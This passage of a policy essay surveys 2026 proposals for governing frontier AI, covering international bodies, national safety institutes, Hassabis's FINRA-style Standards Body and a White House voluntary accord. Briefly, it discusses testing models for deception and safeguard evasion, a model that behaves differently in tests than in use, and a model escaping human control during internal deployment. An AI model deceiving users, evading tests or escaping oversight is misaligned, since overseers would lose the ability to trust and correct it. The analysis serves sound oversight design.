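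Ho and colleagues propose to change the incentives by having states ban AI products from uncertified countries, as they already ban flights from places without ICAO certification. Many countries also follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards without being full members. But this kind of pressure works best on countries that need someone else's market or technology. It would have much less effect on the rival whose cooperation matters most, one with its own chips, models and customers.

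Belfield's answer seems more promising. He argues that independent tests could show how much a particular model helps with biological or cyber attacks, giving governments evidence on a question where they now have conflicting opinions. A government can worry about terrorists using its own companies' models whether or not it trusts its rival. This makes an agreement on misuse easier to imagine than one on the pace of AI development, where each side would suspect the other of cheating to get ahead.

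### Acting in time

The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) treats the four years from 1953 to 1957 as the formative period. If Hassabis is right that AGI is three to five years away, even four years is a long time.

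Starting small would help. Ho and colleagues would let a few frontier states deal with urgent risks before a wider membership agrees on permanent rules. PassBlue suggests that the UN use its current reform programme to set up a small evaluation unit instead of starting with a full agency. The unit could begin work fairly soon, although developers would still need to give it access to their models.

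Governments can also become more ambitious in a crisis. Dafoe, one of Ho's co-authors, and Waqar Zaidi had earlier studied nuclear diplomacy between 1944 and 1951. They found that the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Most of those proposals failed, but the episode gives some reason to prepare plans that no government would adopt today. Leicht may be right that states will sign only when their incentives change, but a workable draft could help them act faster when that happens.

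### Where things stand in late 2026

No existing body combines the functions that Ho and colleagues proposed. There are several partial efforts, with overlapping memberships and aims.

| Effort | What it involves | Nearest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Meetings at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | None, though they have supported work like the Commission's |
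| UN scientific panel | Expert assessments of AI for governments | Commission on Frontier AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | A yearly meeting of states, companies and civil society | None so far |
| China's proposed organisation | Global cooperation on AI, open to all countries | Parts of the Collaborative and the Governance Organisation |
| Manchester Compact | Principles that Britain wants countries to agree on in 2027 | A light version of the Governance Organisation |

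Wasil (2024) recalls in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that governments at the Bletchley Park summit recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm". The summits' most useful product may be the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio. It is close to the less formal panel that Ho and colleagues suggested as an alternative to a full commission. The summits have been less successful at keeping governments in agreement. Before the Paris meeting, GovAI wrote that success depended partly on senior American and Chinese engagement. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final declaration.

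The UN panel comes closest to matching one of the four models. Both supporters and critics call it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Its mandate requires geographic and gender balance, which should make its findings more acceptable around the world but could also make consensus harder to reach. The mandate excludes military AI, which leaves an awkward gap because civilian models can have military uses. PassBlue complains more broadly that the UN is present where people feel the effects of AI but not where companies build it, and neither the panel nor a yearly dialogue changes that.

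China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Like the Collaborative, it would emphasise sharing technology with developing countries. It would also try to align national rules, which overlaps with the Governance Organisation's role. Open membership would give poorer states a place from the start. But America is unlikely to welcome a body that its main rival designed, for much the same reason that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

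Britain's plan is the newest. "We need to draw a line in the sand" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's hope of using the country's G20 presidency to agree a Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place to seek their agreement than a group of Western allies. The compact's value will depend heavily on who carries out the independent checks and what access they get. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026). If other governments also wait, they could agree on the compact but have no regulators with the legal power to apply it.

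## The case for national testing and a US-led standards body

Governments can test frontier models without waiting for an international agreement, and several already have safety institutes to do this. The titles and opening lines of the newsletter's spring 2026 issues don't show what its writers want those institutes to do, or which rules for frontier models they favour. The issues came out before Hassabis proposed a new standards body in July, so they can't include an opinion on it. Google DeepMind's dealings with the institutes are much better documented.

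### What the institutes do with Google DeepMind

Safety institutes differ in what they can make a company do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, while Britain's institute has no regulatory powers. The American institute is part of a standards agency, and Singapore made an existing university centre its institute.

Britain's institute therefore depends on companies' goodwill. Google DeepMind has worked with it on testing since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two extended their partnership to research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list three topics:

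- how to monitor a model's chain of thought;
- how models might damage people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly;
- how AI might affect the economy, which researchers will study by simulating real-world tasks.

The second and third go beyond the severe harms covered in the 2025 AGI safety paper. The company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the partners will publish joint reports. But Isaac and Larter don't mention a minimum testing time or any power to delay a release.

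The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI CERTs, a site that promotes AI certifications. OpenAI and Anthropic already took part on similar terms. These agreements are also voluntary. The companies share unreleased versions of their models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, which lets testers see what an attacker who defeated the safeguards could do.

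An international network of institutes grew out of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* explains that members promised to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but each could decide what that meant. Before the first meeting, planned for San Francisco that November, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged members to settle their goals and deadlines. Governments are still founding institutes. On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create one, following up a commitment from Seoul, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

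The Carnegie Endowment thought the network's success would depend largely on whether its members' frameworks were compatible. If Germany, the UK and the US each test a model in their own way, the developer has to go through three sets of tests and the governments can't easily compare the results. If they agree on methods, one institute could test for biological risks and another for cyber risks, and each could rely on the other's findings.

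### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a single American body to test frontier models. He argues that a commercial and geopolitical race is making AI advance faster than anyone's understanding of it. He expects AGI soon and uses a demanding definition of it, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He told Axios that today's cyber risks should serve as an early warning (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026).

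The process would work as follows:

1. **Deciding which models count.** The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Less capable models, such as those from many start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
2. **Encouraging good practice.** The developer of a frontier model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details, protect its systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
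3. **Submitting the model.** At first, labs would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release".
4. **Testing it.** The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological threats. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check whether people could read the model's reasoning.
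5. **Updating the tests.** The body would revise them perhaps every quarter. It would consult the labs at first, but later write secret tests of its own, so that labs couldn't train models to do well on the exam without making them safer.
6. **Making a pass compulsory.** Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.
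7. **Slowing down.** If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Several important details are missing. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before release would still comply with the wording. Hassabis also doesn't give a pass mark or say which official would decide that the tests were ready to become law.

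### The brokers' regulator as a model

Hassabis borrows the design from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call such a body a potentially reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. They are less sure that it can handle what is unusual about AI.

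| | FINRA | The proposed Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who it examines | Thousands of brokerage firms | A small number of frontier labs |
| Participation | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, then a condition of entering the US market |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Supervision | The SEC | Federal, with no agency named |
| What examiners look for | Breaches of established rules | Dangerous abilities, using methods that are still immature |
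| What findings could reveal | Mostly business and customer information | Possibly national security secrets |

The analogy works best for money and expertise, because frontier labs can pay for examiners whom a government department would struggle to hire. A federal agency can also overrule the body if it becomes too close to the labs.

Member funding works less well in a very small industry. If five labs paid equal shares, one departure would cost the body a fifth of its budget, whereas losing a typical firm would barely affect FINRA's. A lab that could threaten to leave would therefore have a lot of influence during the voluntary stage.

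Secrecy is another difference from FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it shared too little with the security agencies, the government might learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary first. If it worked too closely with them, it could become a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections.

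### One model's month of testing

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 October. The model scores above the thresholds, so the lab hands it over to examiners on 1 September. Two weeks later, they find that it gives too much help with attacks on the computers that run a water supply. The lab strengthens the safeguards and returns the model on 20 September, which leaves the examiners eleven days to retest it.

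During the voluntary stage, the lab could release the model on 1 October even if the examiners still had doubts. Under the compulsory rules, failing the tests would keep the model out of the American market. The lab could still use the model internally, and the proposal would not clearly stop it from releasing the model abroad.

If someone discovered a serious flaw after the model passed, the lab would work with the Standards Body to fix it. This is feasible for a model on the lab's own servers but much harder for one whose weights are public.

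A month is also a short time to find rare behaviour. Suppose the model deceives its user in one of every 1,000 tasks, at random. Examiners who ran 1,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing no deception. With 3,000 tasks, the chance would fall to about 5%. More computing power would therefore help if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, but only then, and this supports Hassabis's case for generous funding.

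### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown would let labs pause without falling behind one another. The leading developers can already discuss one through the Frontier Model Forum, of which Google DeepMind is a founding member. But an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law, and an industry forum can do little to make an unwilling company comply. A federally supervised body could have a stronger legal basis if Congress gave it the authority. Hassabis does not specify what evidence would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or how anyone would check that the labs had complied.

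Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more emphasis on a slowdown than Hassabis, who would use one only if needed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes Amodei as one of the most outspoken voices calling for a slowdown. In September he said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion", whereas Hassabis has proposed one.

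In 2023, Sam Altman and OpenAI's other leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA. It would cover more countries than Hassabis's plan but be much harder to start. Hassabis has also cited the IAEA, so he may see an American body as a first step towards an international one, not a substitute for it.

### Objections to the plan

**Industry would pay its own examiner.** Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA partly addresses this problem by having more public than industry representatives on its board, though public members can have conflicts of interest too. A single standards body would at least prevent labs from shopping around for a lenient examiner. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and use only neutral funding for deciding what "safe" means, while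 labs would pay for shared testing equipment.

In a Roosevelt Institute article on financial crises and AI, Steele (2026) similarly concludes that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require government approval for any private examiner and let the government step in when the examiner fails. Hassabis's plan is compatible with both conditions, but a law would need to spell them out, because "federally overseen" could mean anything from a veto over every decision to an annual report.

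**The rules might favour large companies.** Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most small developers. But the established labs would help write the first tests, and a month's delay would hurt them less than it would hurt a start-up whose only product was its first frontier model. The body could reduce this advantage by basing its fees on revenue and moving quickly to tests the labs hadn't helped write.

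**Foreign developers might not submit their models.** During the voluntary stage, a Chinese lab would have little reason to show an unreleased model to a body that works with American security agencies. Compulsory testing would give the lab a reason if it wanted American customers. It would have much less effect on a lab that published its model's weights, although the US government could forbid American companies to host the untested model.

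**Some dangers arise before release.** A lab can use a powerful model for months to write code or do AI research before it sells access. During that time, the model could escape human control, or a thief could steal it. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders in September after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

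This seems to be the proposal's most serious weakness, because its main check comes at the end of development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already covers some risky internal uses, but the company applies those rules to itself. Starting the review before a model's first large-scale internal use would fix much of the problem, but the labs would probably resist giving examiners access to models at a more commercially sensitive stage.

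A weakness in the science of testing underlies all of these arguments. Models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks, test results are more uncertain than developers report, and a certificate can become outdated when a system changes. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help with the first problem but less with the others, so making a pass compulsory too early could give the public false confidence.

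### What governments have done since July

The idea reached the White House almost immediately. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up the plan. The regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the same report. Technology executives had complained that the government's recent efforts to slow the release of advanced models were arbitrary, and a standing body would offer them predictability as well as safety.

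Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled.

In Congress, a group of senators discussed stronger federal powers over AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation.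 In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The administration chose a voluntary accord instead. Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed it on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. He then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

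Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

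Unlike Hassabis's proposal, the accord sets no common exam that every frontier model must pass. Each company instead hires its own auditor to judge whether its controls work. An AI Frontiers article had warned in July that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest. It preferred compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. But the accord covers internal controls, so it could catch problems that a test just before release would miss. A future law could sensibly combine these audits with a common exam.

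### An American body or a global one

Hassabis hopes an American body would lead to shared international standards. The alternative is to build a global institution that includes China from the start. The choice depends on how far American influence reaches and how much time is left.

Supporters of a US-led body must assume that most developers of dangerous models are American or need American customers, that allies would accept the body's judgements, and that Washington would enforce them against its own companies. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. It would be good evidence for the approach if the British or German institute began to rely on the body's results, or if a foreign lab submitted a model before it had to. It would be even better evidence if the body delayed a profitable American release and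 the delay held.

Supporters of a global body must assume that Washington and Beijing would each let outsiders examine some of their most valuable technology, and that they could agree on terms before the most dangerous models arrived. A successful joint exercise, such as American and Chinese testers running the same biological-risk test and getting the same results, would help their case. A serious incident caused by a model that never entered the American market would also help it, because a US-led body would have had little power to prevent it.

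The American option would be faster to set up, because it needs the agreement of only one government and a few companies. Even so, five months after Hassabis published his plan, the US has voluntary audits and no standards body. Starting in America could also make later cooperation harder, because China would be unlikely to join the body or trust its results if it grew too close to the intelligence agencies. Publishing the test methods while keeping dangerous findings secret would make a wider agreement more feasible.

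The newsletter's spring issues don't indicate which approach its writers prefer. Krier gave input on the 2023 paper on international institutions, but that doesn't show that he favoured a global body over starting with the US.
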